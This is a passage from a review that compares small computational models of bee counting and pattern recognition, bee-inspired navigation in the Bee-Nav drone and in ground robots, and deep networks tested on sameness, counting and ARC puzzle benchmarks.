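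### Counting with four neurons

Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy*, assumed that a honeybee choosing between displays of two and four shapes flies close to the display and passes over the shapes one at a time, rather than forming a picture of the whole display. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items*, found that bumblebees inspect displays in this way.

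The model's visual neuron covers an angle of 60 degrees. At a distance d from the display, it therefore sees a circle with a diameter of

2 · d · tan 30°

which is about 1.2 centimetres at a distance of 1 centimetre and 2.3 at a distance of 2. Flying over the display is like moving a small spotlight across it, and the problem becomes one of counting flickers.

| Neuron | Input | What its activity indicates |
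|---|---|---|
| Brightness | The small area in view | A change between light and dark |
| Brightness memory | Strong signal from the brightness neuron, and its own output | That a change happened recently |
| Counting memory | Weak signal from the brightness neuron, and its own output | Roughly how many changes have happened |
| Evaluation | Excitation from the brightness memory, inhibition from the counting memory | A low number when high, a high number when low |

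Both memories feed back onto themselves, so their activity fades gradually. Suppose a counter gains 1 for each item and loses a tenth of its value before the next. After one, two, three and four items, it stands at 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44. The steps get smaller, so larger numbers are harder to tell apart.

To choose two items over four, the simulated bee leaves a display if the evaluation neuron's activity falls below about 0.8. If it finishes scanning before that happens, it lands. The network then resets. Reversing the rule makes the bee choose the larger number. In both cases, the bee judges each display separately rather than comparing them.

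Vasas and Chittka gave the network the visual input from a bee's real flight path, published in *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018). The network accepted and rejected the same displays as the bee. They also tested it on the displays from the honeybee experiment on zero. Nobody had published flight paths for that experiment, so they assumed an ideal path that crossed each shape once. The network could distinguish numbers up to a limit of between four and six, and did better when the numbers were further apart. After training to choose the display with fewer shapes, it preferred a blank display. It also chose zero over two, which the honeybees had failed to do.

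These results show that the tasks are easy for a bee that scans perfectly, but they are weaker evidence about real honeybees, because nobody knows how they scanned in the zero experiment. Vasas and Chittka also set the weights by hand, so the model does not explain how a bee would learn the task. They expect a real circuit to need more neurons, perhaps tens, to cope with noise. Because the network counts changes in brightness, it should also count a single striped shape several times, which is a problem if bees respond to the number of objects.

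The model makes predictions that experimenters can test. A pause in the middle of a scan should make the bee underestimate the count, because the counting memory fades. Forcing the bee to view the display from further away should make its count less accurate. The circuit should also be colour-blind, because its input comes from the part of the visual system that detects motion.

### Recognising a pattern by flying past it

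Scanning may also help bees recognise patterns that don't involve number. In a Y-maze where they had to decide from a fixed distance, honeybees had failed to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, which is the same cross rotated by 45 degrees. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* reports that 40 bumblebees learned to tell the signs apart when they could fly as close as they liked. By the end of training, about 92 per cent of their choices were correct.

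The films suggest that the bumblebees told the signs apart by looking at them up close. They approached the signs at random from a distance, and only 15 of 25 flew first to the correct one. They then slowed down and spent about a second and a half inspecting the sign from a few centimetres away, mostly its lower part. Using movement in this way to control what the eyes take in is called active vision. The bees still chose correctly when the researchers showed only the bottom halves of the signs, but not when they showed only the top halves.

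In *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025), HaDi MaBouDi and co-workers built the scanning movements into a model with 5,625 light receptors, 625 neurons in the lamina, 250 in the medulla and 50 in the lobula. The simulated bee flies sideways and takes in five overlapping views. Each lobula neuron receives signals from five medulla neurons, one for each view, with delays that make all five signals arrive together. It can therefore respond to something that unfolds over time, such as a vertical edge moving from left to right.

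The network first learned, without any reward, from 50,000 short sequences of views taken from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes. One rule strengthened connections between neurons that were active together, and another adjusted the inhibition between lobula neurons so that they did not all respond to the same thing. The lobula neurons came to respond most strongly to edges at particular angles moving in particular directions, as some neurons in real insects do. Training on scrambled pictures did not produce this organisation.

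The simulated bees learned which sign brought a reward only after that. The lobula neurons sent signals to Kenyon cells, and reward or punishment changed the connections from these cells to a single output neuron. How well the simulated bees did depended heavily on how they looked at the signs.

| Scanning method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, at 0.1 metres per second | At least 98% |
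| Lower half, at 0.1 metres per second | At least 96% |
| Faster scan, at 0.3 metres per second | 70% |
| Whole sign, at 0.1 metres per second | 60 to 63% |
| No movement | 60% |

Scanning only part of a sign worked better than scanning the whole sign, because a full scan activated many of the same lobula neurons for both signs. At a simulated distance of 10 centimetres, the model could not tell the signs apart, which fits the bumblebees' random first approaches.

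The model also learned to recognise a photograph of a human face, as honeybees had done in an earlier experiment. It picked out the rewarded face from unfamiliar ones, but like the honeybees it failed when the faces were upside down. A version with 36 lobula neurons could still recognise the face, but one with 16 could not, although 16 were enough for the two signs. Recognising a face here means telling a few images apart by their edges, and the model has no concept of a face.

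The researchers chose the scanning path for the model. Films of bumblebees supported this choice for the two signs, but the researchers also used the lower-half scan for the faces and other patterns, which the bees may have scanned differently. The model also failed a task that honeybees can solve, recognising how stripes at different angles are arranged in the four quarters of a pattern. This task probably requires a longer scan and a way to remember one part of the pattern while looking at the next.

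### What movement and built-in structure save

An earlier model that takes in a whole image at once needs 480 units and 50 inputs to estimate the number of items, up to five. Vasas and Chittka's model needs only four neurons because the bee's flight brings the items into view one at a time. The scanning model also relies on movement, since a well-chosen scan across part of a sign makes two similar patterns easy to distinguish.

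The four neurons only turn an orderly series of flickers into an estimate of number. Other neurons have to steer the flight, keep the bee at the right distance, remember which shapes it has already visited and decide when the scan is over.

All four models also have useful structure before the first rewarded trial.

| Model | Neurons | Supplied in advance | Changed by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Chittka | 4,102 | Random wiring and a limit on active Kenyon cells | Connections to and from Kenyon cells |
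| Cope and colleagues | 5,158 | Random wiring, weaker responses to repeats and a threshold for novelty | Connections to output neurons |
| Vasas and Chittka | 4 | All weights, the flight path and the landing rule | Nothing |
| *A neuromorphic model of active vision* | 6,550 before the mushroom body, plus Kenyon cells and one output | The flight path and edge detectors learned from natural scenes | Connections from Kenyon cells to the output |

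In a real bee, this structure would come from evolution and early experience. If the scanning model is right, bees reared with little to look at should later be worse at learning patterns.

### Sufficient neurons and the bee's own neurons

A small network that solves a task shows that a large one is unnecessary, but not that the bee uses the same method, because very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. For example, the model in *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* solves positive patterning without the structures that Peng and Chittka's model relies on.

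Models that simulate the mushroom body use different learning rules. In Peng and Chittka's model, reward weakens the connections from active Kenyon cells to the reward output, whether or not the output neuron is firing. In the model by Cope and colleagues, reward strengthens the connections from Kenyon cells only if the output neuron is also active. Both models reproduce negative patterning, so the bees' success at that task doesn't show which rule is right, but recordings from the connections themselves could.

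Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, finds the same disagreement across 25 years of mushroom-body models and concludes that the real learning rule is still unknown. Much less is known about number. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, there is almost no evidence about how invertebrate brains process it.

The models are also specialised. In *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing*, Hines, Nordström and Barron (2026) describe existing models of visual learning in insects as "quite bespoke", because they work only for the images and tasks they were built for. Their own model turns any image into a sparse pattern across 1,024 simulated Kenyon cells, and other researchers can connect the model to different learning circuits. They trained it by gradient descent on ordinary photographs, so they do not present it as an account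 of how a bee's visual system develops.

There is some evidence that one circuit can serve several purposes. In *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory*, Ardin, Peng and colleagues (2016) used a model of odour learning in fruit flies to store the views along a desert ant's route. They estimated that the ant's mushroom body could hold hundreds of separate images. The models by Peng and Chittka and by Cope and colleagues each perform several tasks without new settings, but each task starts with fresh simulated bees, so earlier learning cannot interfere.

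A real honeybee has to match samples, compare numbers, remember flowers and find its way home with one brain. Adding up the sizes of the separate models would not give the number of neurons it needs. The tasks could share some circuits, which would lower the total, but the bee also has to keep its memories from interfering with each other and select the right strategy for the situation. None of the four models tests how many neurons those two functions take.

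### Whether the models explain abstract concepts or explain them away

Vasas and Chittka conclude that counting does not require an internal concept of number. Cope and colleagues describe what their network learns as "a rather limited form of concept learning", and question whether learning an abstract concept is a higher cognitive process. They cite Morgan's Canon, the rule that scientists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. The rule is useful only if we know which processes are higher, and a model that learns sameness with a few extra inhibitory neurons puts the usual ranking in doubt.

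Giurfa's test for a concept is whether learning transfers to new stimuli, and he welcomes Cope's model as showing how a simple circuit can support conceptual knowledge. By that test, the model, a network of about 5,000 simple units, also has the concept of sameness, and we cannot say that artificial networks in general lack this kind of flexibility. If a concept must represent a relation between two things, the model lacks the concept of sameness, and honeybees may lack it too.

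The models weaken the argument that a bee must be reasoning if it passes a transfer test. They also change how we should expect bees to behave in other situations, which experimenters can test.

The four-neuron circuit, for instance, should be unable to pick the middle of three numbers, because its landing rule has a single cut-off. Existing results already suggest that the circuit is incomplete. Honeybees shown a sample of three items could then choose three over two and also three over four. A single cut-off cannot produce both choices, so the bees would need at least a way to store the sample's value and compare each display with it.

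A similar test could show whether honeybees recognise sameness or only respond to novelty. An experimenter could show a bee both colours shortly before it enters the maze, then show one of them again as the sample. The Kenyon cells should respond weakly to both colours, so Cope's circuit would have little basis for choosing between them. A bee that compares each colour with the sample should still choose correctly.

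## Robots that navigate like bees

The simulated bees in these models flew without wind, and in two of the models the programmers supplied the flight path. A robot has to cope with wind and find its own path. Its camera tilts, its estimate of its own position drifts, clouds change the light, and each wrong turn changes what the robot sees next. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap.

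Webb (2020), in *Robots with insect brains*, gives the example of dragonfly neurons that respond more strongly the longer a small target moves along a steady path, because activity spreads ahead to where the target should appear next. Researchers had recorded these neurons in insects that could not move. When engineers put a model of the neurons on a wheeled robot, every turn towards the target shifted the whole scene across the camera. The model therefore also needed information about the robot's own movements, which suggests that the dragonfly's neurons receive such signals too.

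A robot that navigates successfully shows that its mechanism can work with real sensors in a real place but, like a simulation, does not prove that an insect uses the same mechanism.

*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a navigation system for small drones that applies this kind of test to an idea about honeybees. Before a honeybee starts to forage, it makes one or more short learning flights near the hive. Afterwards it can fly far away along a winding route and come back almost straight. Path integration can account for most of the return, and remembered views help at the end, but it is unclear what the bee learns about those views. *Direct learning of home vector direction for insect-inspired robot navigation* (2024) had already shown the idea working in simulation.

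### Path integration as the teacher

The Bee-Nav drone has four rotors and a camera that points at a curved mirror, so each picture shows the whole surroundings. It performs path integration using a ground-facing optic flow sensor, a laser that measures height and a gyroscope that measures turns. The team switched off the magnetic compass and used GPS only to record outdoor flights.

In a new place, the drone first flies a series of widening loops around home and takes pictures at up to 36 points. Path integration supplies the correct answer for each picture, which is the home vector from the drone's point of view. Suppose the drone estimates that it is 4 metres east and 3 metres north of home, and it is facing east. Home is then 4 metres behind it and 3 metres to its right. A small network receives the picture and outputs its own estimate of these two distances. Training reduces the loss

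L = (h_x − v_x)² + (h_y − v_y)²

where h is the network's estimate and v is the vector from path integration. Nobody has to label the pictures, and the drone never has to see home itself.

Sliding a panorama sideways produces the view the drone would have had facing another way. The team did this in one-degree steps, turning 36 pictures into 12,960 training views. They used two networks, a "compact" one with 868 weights (3.4 kilobytes) and an "attention" one with 10,820 (42.3 kilobytes). The attention network also learns which parts of the picture to emphasise. The team usually trained the networks on a laptop after the learning flight, but the drone's own computer could do it too. In one version, that computer trained the network during the flight and finished a minute after landing.

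The loops imitate the learning flights of wasps rather than those of honeybees. Ou and colleagues also tried a plain spiral, which always kept home on the same side of the drone, so a network could learn to use a visible part of the drone, such as an antenna, as a false landmark. In a nearly bare arena, the average error in direction was 17 degrees after a spiral flight and 7 degrees after the wasp-like loops. In an arena full of objects, the two patterns worked about equally well.

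### The return flight

After training, the drone flies out along a preset route and keeps its home vector up to date. It then flies straight to where path integration places home. Because of drift, this is usually the wrong spot, so the network takes over. The drone takes a picture, turns in the direction the network indicates and moves forward by

s = 0.13 · d + 0.1

where d is the estimated distance to home in metres. An estimate of 5 metres gives a step of 0.75 metres, and the steps get shorter as the drone approaches. After each step it takes a new picture.

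Path integration also drifts during the learning flight, so the network learns from vectors that are slightly wrong. The drone can tolerate these errors because a short step usually brings it closer to home as long as the direction is off by less than 90 degrees. If the drone is 2 metres from home and takes a step of 0.36 metres in a direction 40 degrees off, it ends up 1.74 metres from home. In the indoor arena, most errors in direction were below 40 degrees, and the drone got home, though often by a crooked path.

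### How much ground the drone must learn

The method works only if path integration brings the drone back into the area it has learned. Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 three-minute search flights, each followed by a straight return, with about as much drift as their drone had. For 99 per cent of the returns to end inside the learned area, it had to cover 3.84 per cent of the total flight area. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the learned circle's radius must still be about a fifth of that of the whole flight area.

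Better path integration shrinks the circle. With a compass and an efficient insect-inspired way of measuring distance, the circle shrank to 0.24 per cent of the area, or about a twentieth of the radius. A more accurate visual method without a compass needed 0.74 per cent, and it would take far more computing power, which would defeat the purpose.

The team's rough estimate for honeybees is 3.4 per cent. It is based on bees that followed a dance for food 2,300 metres away and typically began searching about 200 metres from the food. Some of that error may come from the dance rather than the bee's path integration, so the estimate may be too high.

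### Flights indoors, outdoors and in wind

A flight counted as a success if the drone came within half a metre of home.

| Test | Network | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor arena, final approach only | Both | 48 of 48 |
| Three indoor settings and a tennis court, 30 to 110 metres | Compact | 17 of 17 |
| Large open field in light wind, 200 to 330 metres | Attention | 4 of 5 |
| The same field in strong wind | Attention | 2 of 4 |

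Another flight in the open field, of about 600 metres, succeeded, bringing the total to seven of ten long flights, or 70 per cent. *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate*, an account by MAVLab, the Delft laboratory that led the work, gives this as the success rate in windy conditions, but half of the ten flights took place on days with little wind.

These distances are how far the drones flew, not how far they were from home. On the 600-metre trip, the drone returned along an almost straight path of 150 metres, so it cannot have been much further away than that, whereas honeybees return from several kilometres away. Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees* misleadingly describes the drones as homing from 600 metres away.

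The samples are also small. A system that works 90 per cent of the time would still succeed 17 times in a row about one time in six, and the difference between four of five and two of four could easily be chance. The stronger evidence that wind causes failures is its effect on the images. In winds above 5 metres per second, with gusts above 10, the drone had to lean by up to 30 degrees to hold its course. This made the horizon wavy in the panorama and landmarks appear at the wrong height. Software corrected part of the distortion, but the network remained less accurate, especially away from the path of the learning flight. Sun glare also caused errors.

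The open field was difficult even without wind because it had few nearby landmarks. The team placed an orange pole and two other large objects near home but still needed the larger network. In a comparison on 26 pictures from the field, the compact network was sometimes wrong by more than 90 degrees, which would send the drone away from home.

The drone also cannot detect when it has arrived. The home spot has no visible marker, so the experimenters ended each flight when the drone was close enough. A working system would need to recognise its landing place and search for it if the network failed.

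### Memory and computing compared with a map

Most robots that navigate by themselves use simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The robot picks out features in its camera images, works out their positions in three dimensions and locates itself among them, adding new features to the map as it moves. Ou and colleagues ran a popular version, ORB-SLAM 2, on video from one of their indoor test sites. The map took up about 600 megabytes, and the program used more than two cores of a desktop processor.

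That is about 14,000 times the memory of the larger Bee-Nav network, or about 4,500 times if the network's 90-kilobyte input picture is also counted. The compact network needs about 3.4 million multiplications and additions per picture and the larger one about 31 million, which is little work for a modern processor.

The ratio exaggerates the advantage in some ways. ORB-SLAM 2 dates from 2017 and was not designed to save memory, and the team gave it detailed video. The most compact mapping system they cite runs on a tiny flying robot and uses 500 kilobytes for an area of 4 by 5 metres, about 12 times the larger network's 42 kilobytes. The 42 kilobytes also exclude the training pictures and the rest of the software. Training on the laptop meant transferring about 100 megabytes of data.

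A map also lets a robot plan a route between any two places on it, whereas the Bee-Nav network can only point the robot home from nearby. That may be enough for a drone that inspects plants in a greenhouse and returns to one charging station. Guido de Croon, who leads the project, told Scientific American that Bee-Nav would fit on a drone weighing 50 or even 30 grams, though the test flights used a larger drone with a computer the size of a credit card. Sean Humbert, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, pointed out that a drone in a cluttered place will also need to avoid obstacles and plan its path.

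### Why such a small network is enough

Both of Bee-Nav's networks are deep networks, with five and eight layers, and both learn by gradient descent, so Bee-Nav is not evidence that engineers should replace deep networks with something closer to a bee's brain. The networks can be small because the rest of the system simplifies their task. Path integration guides the robot over the long journey without any memory of the land in between, and it also supplies the correct outputs for training. Each network only has to interpret views of one small area and extract one piece of information from them.

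*Visual Homing in Outdoor Robots Using Mushroom Body Circuits and Learning Walks* (Gattaux, Serres and colleagues, 2025) describes a model car with a more insect-like network. It has 5,000 simulated Kenyon cells, of which only 50 respond to any one view. The car learns without gradient descent. When it sees a view with home on its left, it sets the connections from the active cells to a "left" output to zero, and it does the same with a "right" output when home is on its right. The learned weights fit in less than 9 kilobytes. The car found its way back from up to 18 metres, although a person drove it during learning and GPS replaced path integration.

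Ou and colleagues tested a version of this mushroom-body model against their compact network in simulation. Among simple shapes, the mushroom-body model usually got home by a winding route. In a forest it often got stuck, even with 50,000 Kenyon cells, while the compact network flew home reliably. Bee-Nav's own designers ran this comparison, and it does not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the mushroom-body model learned only "left" or "right" while the compact network learned a full vector. Still, it gives no reason to think that Bee-Nav would work better without gradient descent.

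### A robot that decides when to learn

Bee-Nav's learning flight follows a fixed pattern regardless of how well the learning is going. Desert ants, by contrast, adjust their learning walks around the nest as they gain experience. In *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026) reproduced much of this behaviour with a 15-kilogram wheeled robot on a lawn at the University of Sussex.

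The robot estimates the direction home in two ways, one using path integration and the other using a mushroom-body model with 20,000 Kenyon cells. While the estimates differ by more than 25 degrees, the robot circles the nest. The disagreement adds up over time, and when the total reaches a threshold, the robot stops, spins on the spot and takes about five pictures. Path integration provides the direction for each picture. As the visual estimate improves, the two estimates agree more often, and the robot heads outward and spins less.

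The team trained the robot from scratch six times and recorded 44 learning walks. The robot's furthest distance from the nest averaged 4 metres on the first walk and 15 metres from the fifth walk onward, while its spins fell from 6.7 to 2.8 per minute. The team also carried the robot 12 metres from the nest and let it search for the nest using vision alone. The centre of its search was about 14 metres from the nest on average before any learning, and less than 2 metres away in the later tests.

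Two problems also appeared on the lawn. Within a metre of the nest, a small error in position greatly changes the direction home, and nearly a third of the pictures there had a direction more than 90 degrees wrong. Learning still worked, probably because the errors cancelled out over many pictures. The visual estimate was also unstable, changing by an average of 45 degrees between readings a tenth of a second apart. The robot could not steer by it until the team added a ring of eight units, modelled on the central complex, that combined successive readings.

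The walking robot learns more when its two sources of information disagree, a modest kind of flexibility that Bee-Nav lacks. Ou and colleagues suggest giving Bee-Nav a similar ability, with a network that also estimates its own uncertainty and starts a new learning flight if the surroundings have changed. The walking robot was not fully independent, because a person had to return it to the exact nest position and reset its path integration after each walk.

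### What Bee-Nav leaves out

Bee-Nav stores one home location and no feeding sites, so it cannot take shortcuts between feeding sites as some honeybees do. Its designers point out that conventional software could easily add such shortcuts by subtracting stored vectors, but they expect this to be harder with a neural network alone. The system has no cognitive map, so it cannot show whether bees have one.

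The drone also follows a preset route, so it does not choose where to go. It encounters nothing like a flower that has run dry or a nestmate advertising a better one. A radio link alone would not let drones share locations as bees do by dancing. Each drone measures its heading from its own starting direction, so a second drone could not interpret its vectors unless the two shared a reference, as honeybees do with the sun.

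### Whether honeybees learn in the same way

If honeybees learn home vectors from imperfect path integration, their flights should become more crooked once they enter the area they have learned. Ou and colleagues looked for this in radar tracks from an earlier study. They measured crookedness as

τ = 1 − (straight-line distance / distance flown)

which is 0 for a perfectly straight flight. In 36 foraging flights, the average was 0.18 on the way back and 0.42 near the hive, and the bees slowed from 5.8 to 4.0 metres per second.

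This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence. A bee looking for the hive entrance or preparing to land would also slow down and turn more. The radar often lost the bees at the far end of their trips, and the tracks bridge those gaps with straight lines, which may make the return look straighter than it was. The researchers also had no learning flights for most of these bees, so they used an average learned area from seven other bees.

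A better test would be to disturb a bee's path integration during its learning flights, then track its later returns. If path integration provides the training signal for what the bee learns on those flights, the bee should make predictable errors near the hive even after its path integration has returned to normal.

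## Tests of deep networks on the abilities bees show

Bee-Nav and the simulated bee circuits were each designed for one or a few of the bee's tasks. The claim that artificial networks lack a bee's flexibility is mainly about general-purpose deep networks. Researchers have tested these networks on sameness, counting and puzzles without instructions, but seldom in a way that allows a direct comparison with bees.

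### What a fair comparison needs

The bee and the network should do the same task and meet the same standard. A bee usually chooses between two displays, and researchers treat 60 to 80 per cent correct as a success because guessing would give 50. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in images, usually has to name the exact number of objects, and its testers expect it to be right nearly every time. A rough way to put both on one scale is to assume that the subject either knows the answer or guesses:

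k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the proportion of correct answers, c is the proportion that guessing would produce, and k is the proportion of trials on which the subject knows the answer. A bee that chooses between two options and is right 70 per cent of the time has a k of 0.4. A model with the same k that guessed among ten numbers on the remaining trials would be right 46 per cent of the time. Most people would say that the bee had succeeded and the model had failed, although both knew the answer equally often.

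The number of training trials also matters, although a trial differs between bees and networks. A bee may inspect a display for a second or two while moving, so it sees many slightly different views on each visit, while a picture in a training set provides only one.

Evolution shaped the bee, and earlier training (pretraining) shaped the network. Nobody can convert evolution into a number of training examples, and the size of a genome does not show how much trial and error produced it. But the genome's size does limit what a bee can inherit. The honeybee genome has about 225 million letters, which hold at most 56 megabytes at two bits per letter. The weights of a large language model can take up a thousand times as much, so a bee cannot inherit anything like a language model's store of examples.

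The choice of tasks can favour either bees or networks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a series of AI tests designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Bee researchers choose colours and shapes that bees can see and reward them with sugar. The performance gap on tasks chosen this way may be larger than on most other tasks.

### Sameness and difference

Judging whether two shapes are the same became a well-known weakness of deep networks in 2018, when Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre published *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of a picture, had already surpassed people at sorting photographs into a thousand categories after training on millions of photographs. The team trained such networks on 23 puzzles, in each of which the network had to decide whether a picture followed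 a certain rule. The networks learned rules about the arrangement of shapes fairly easily but had trouble with rules that required them to compare two shapes.

In a second experiment, the team generated simple patterns and varied the size of the picture while keeping the rule the same. The same-different task became harder to learn as the number of possible pictures grew, while a rule about arrangement did not. A network that had learned to compare two items should have handled larger pictures, so the team concluded that the networks were memorising pictures.

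Larger networks did not solve the problem. In 2022 Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that convolutional networks did well on new pictures similar to those in training, but much worse when the shapes were substantially different. A honeybee that has learned to match colours can also match gratings, so at this point bees appeared to have a clear advantage.

Better training removed much of the difficulty networks had in judging whether new objects were the same or different. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that had already learned from large collections of images and were then trained a little further on pairs of objects. Both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which use attention to relate the parts of a picture, could then judge new objects. Some of the transformers also judged different kinds of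 picture almost perfectly, especially if they had been trained on shapes without colour or texture. Training on plain shapes probably helped because it left the networks few other features to rely on.

Meta-learning, like pretraining on photographs, can prepare a network to learn the same-different relation. In this method, a network practises on many small tasks, and training adjusts its starting weights so that it can learn the next task from a few examples. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) applied meta-learning to the same convolutional designs that had failed before, and the networks then generalised to new kinds of picture. Their earlier failure was therefore due to how researchers had trained them, not to a limit of the design.

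Meta-learning is loosely analogous to what evolution may have done for bees, which descend from many generations of insects that each had to learn which flowers were worth visiting. But the networks practised on many versions of the same-different task itself, and nothing in a bee's life is known to provide such direct practice.

Recent research has tested harder relations. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) tested whether models can recognise that two pictures share an underlying structure even if they show different things. The study trained models on captions that describe the logic of a picture without naming the objects. This improved networks that process only images, but they still performed worse than a model that also had a language model's knowledge of the world. Honeybees can match stimuli without such knowledge, which suggests that matching requires less understanding than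 recognising the relations in those pictures.

The strongest recent evidence of rule transfer comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one grid changes into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 87.22 per cent using a language model to write and test small programs that turn one grid into the other.

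Solving these puzzles takes far more than matching a colour, so it is no longer plausible that deep networks cannot transfer an abstract rule. But the models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, so the results are weak evidence about vision. To compare a model directly with a bee, a researcher would have to show the model the same displays the bee saw, one after another, and reward it only for the right choice.

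### Counting items in images

Networks have made less progress with counting. Many vision-language models take in images through a network such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *CountVideoBench* (2026) reports that Roni Paiss and co-workers found CLIP could not reliably match a picture to the phrase "a photo of N objects", even when N was small. They blamed its training captions, which seldom give the exact number of objects in a picture, so a network can learn to match them without learning about number. Models built on CLIP and similar networks have the same problem.

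Several generations of vision-language models have recognised objects very well but often miscounted when there were five or more, according to *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Some honeybee experiments found a similar limit of about four. The resemblance may mean little, because bees exceeded this limit when errors brought a bitter taste, and nobody has shown that bees and networks fail for the same reason.

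How well a model counts also depends on what is in the picture. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) varied the number of objects, their colours and textures, the background and the wording of the question, and found that accuracy fell as pictures and questions became more complex. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) used only simple geometric shapes. The models it tested counted reliably when a picture contained one type of shape, but had serious difficulty when it contained several.

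A network that gives a wrong answer may still have information about number. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, examined seven models layer by layer and traced the errors to the last step, which converts the network's internal activity into an answer. Retraining only the output layer improved accuracy by up to 21 per cent. As with the bees trained with quinine, a change in training revealed an ability that the first test had missed.

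Networks reliably count a few identical shapes, the easiest version of the task, whereas honeybees matching two or three items choose correctly about three times in four. Crowded and mixed pictures are harder for networks, but nobody has tested bees on the same pictures. The evidence from 2025 is also old for this field, and a model that can run programs could write one to count the shapes. But as late as October 2026, *CountVideoBench* described counting in still images as unresolved.

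Researchers could usefully give networks the tests by MaBouDi and colleagues in which number conflicted with edge length and other cues. If a network followed the other cues, as the honeybees mostly did, its high score with ordinary pictures would be as hard to interpret as the bees' score.

### Learning from few trials

Bees learn some things in one trial and others in a hundred. The table below compares how much each learner practiced the task with what it had beforehand.

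| Learner | Task | Practice on the task | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Link an odour with sugar | 1 pairing | Evolution and earlier experience |
| Honeybee | Match a sample | 60 trials | Evolution and earlier experience |
| Honeybee | Choose one more or one fewer | 100 trials | Evolution and earlier experience |
| Simulated bee (Cope and colleagues) | Match a sample | 60 trials | Random wiring and a built-in response to novelty |
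| Small transformer trained from scratch | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | About 1,000 puzzles | None |
| Large language model | One new ARC puzzle | A few examples | Training on trillions of fragments of text |

Mithil Vakde trained the transformer in the fifth row (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*) for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, with no pretraining. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers the network had to produce. The network solved 44 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest version of the grid puzzles, but only 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2.

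Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, did better in the 2026 competition, scoring 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Deep networks can therefore learn a variety of abstract rules without first being trained on text from the internet. They still need many more examples than a bee gets in a maze, although the networks' examples cover hundreds of rules and a bee in a matching experiment learns only one.

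With in-context learning, however, a large language model can infer a new rule from a few examples in its input, whereas a honeybee needs dozens of visits to learn a matching rule. The model therefore needs less practice on the task, but the bee needs less experience overall, because a young forager cannot have encountered anything like the amount of material in a language model's training text.

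Of these two counts, practice on the task is the better one for judging how quickly a system will adapt to a new job. Judging how efficiently it learns requires counting everything, including what it inherited, and nobody knows how to do that for the bee. Only the simulated bee has a fully known starting point, and its quick learning suggests that a little built-in structure can replace a great deal of training, at least for one narrow ability.

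### Problems without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has some features in common with the bumblebee's ball and ceiling flower, though no test for AI is closely equivalent. It consists of turn-based computer games played on a grid. The player is not told the rules, the controls or the goal, and has to discover them by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested it on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all the games.

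The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it for each completed level as

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system used and h is a human baseline. A system that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. One that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so aimless exploration is expensive. A system can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level by beating the baseline, up to a cap of 115.

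This makes low scores ambiguous, because a system that solved every level very slowly would also score close to zero. However, counting actions can capture details that a success rate omits, such as the early mistakes that some bumblebees corrected in the two-compartment test.

| Date | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
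| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the written notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

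Scores differ greatly between the two setups. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning its operators allowed, and at least 96.7 per cent in the adapted one.

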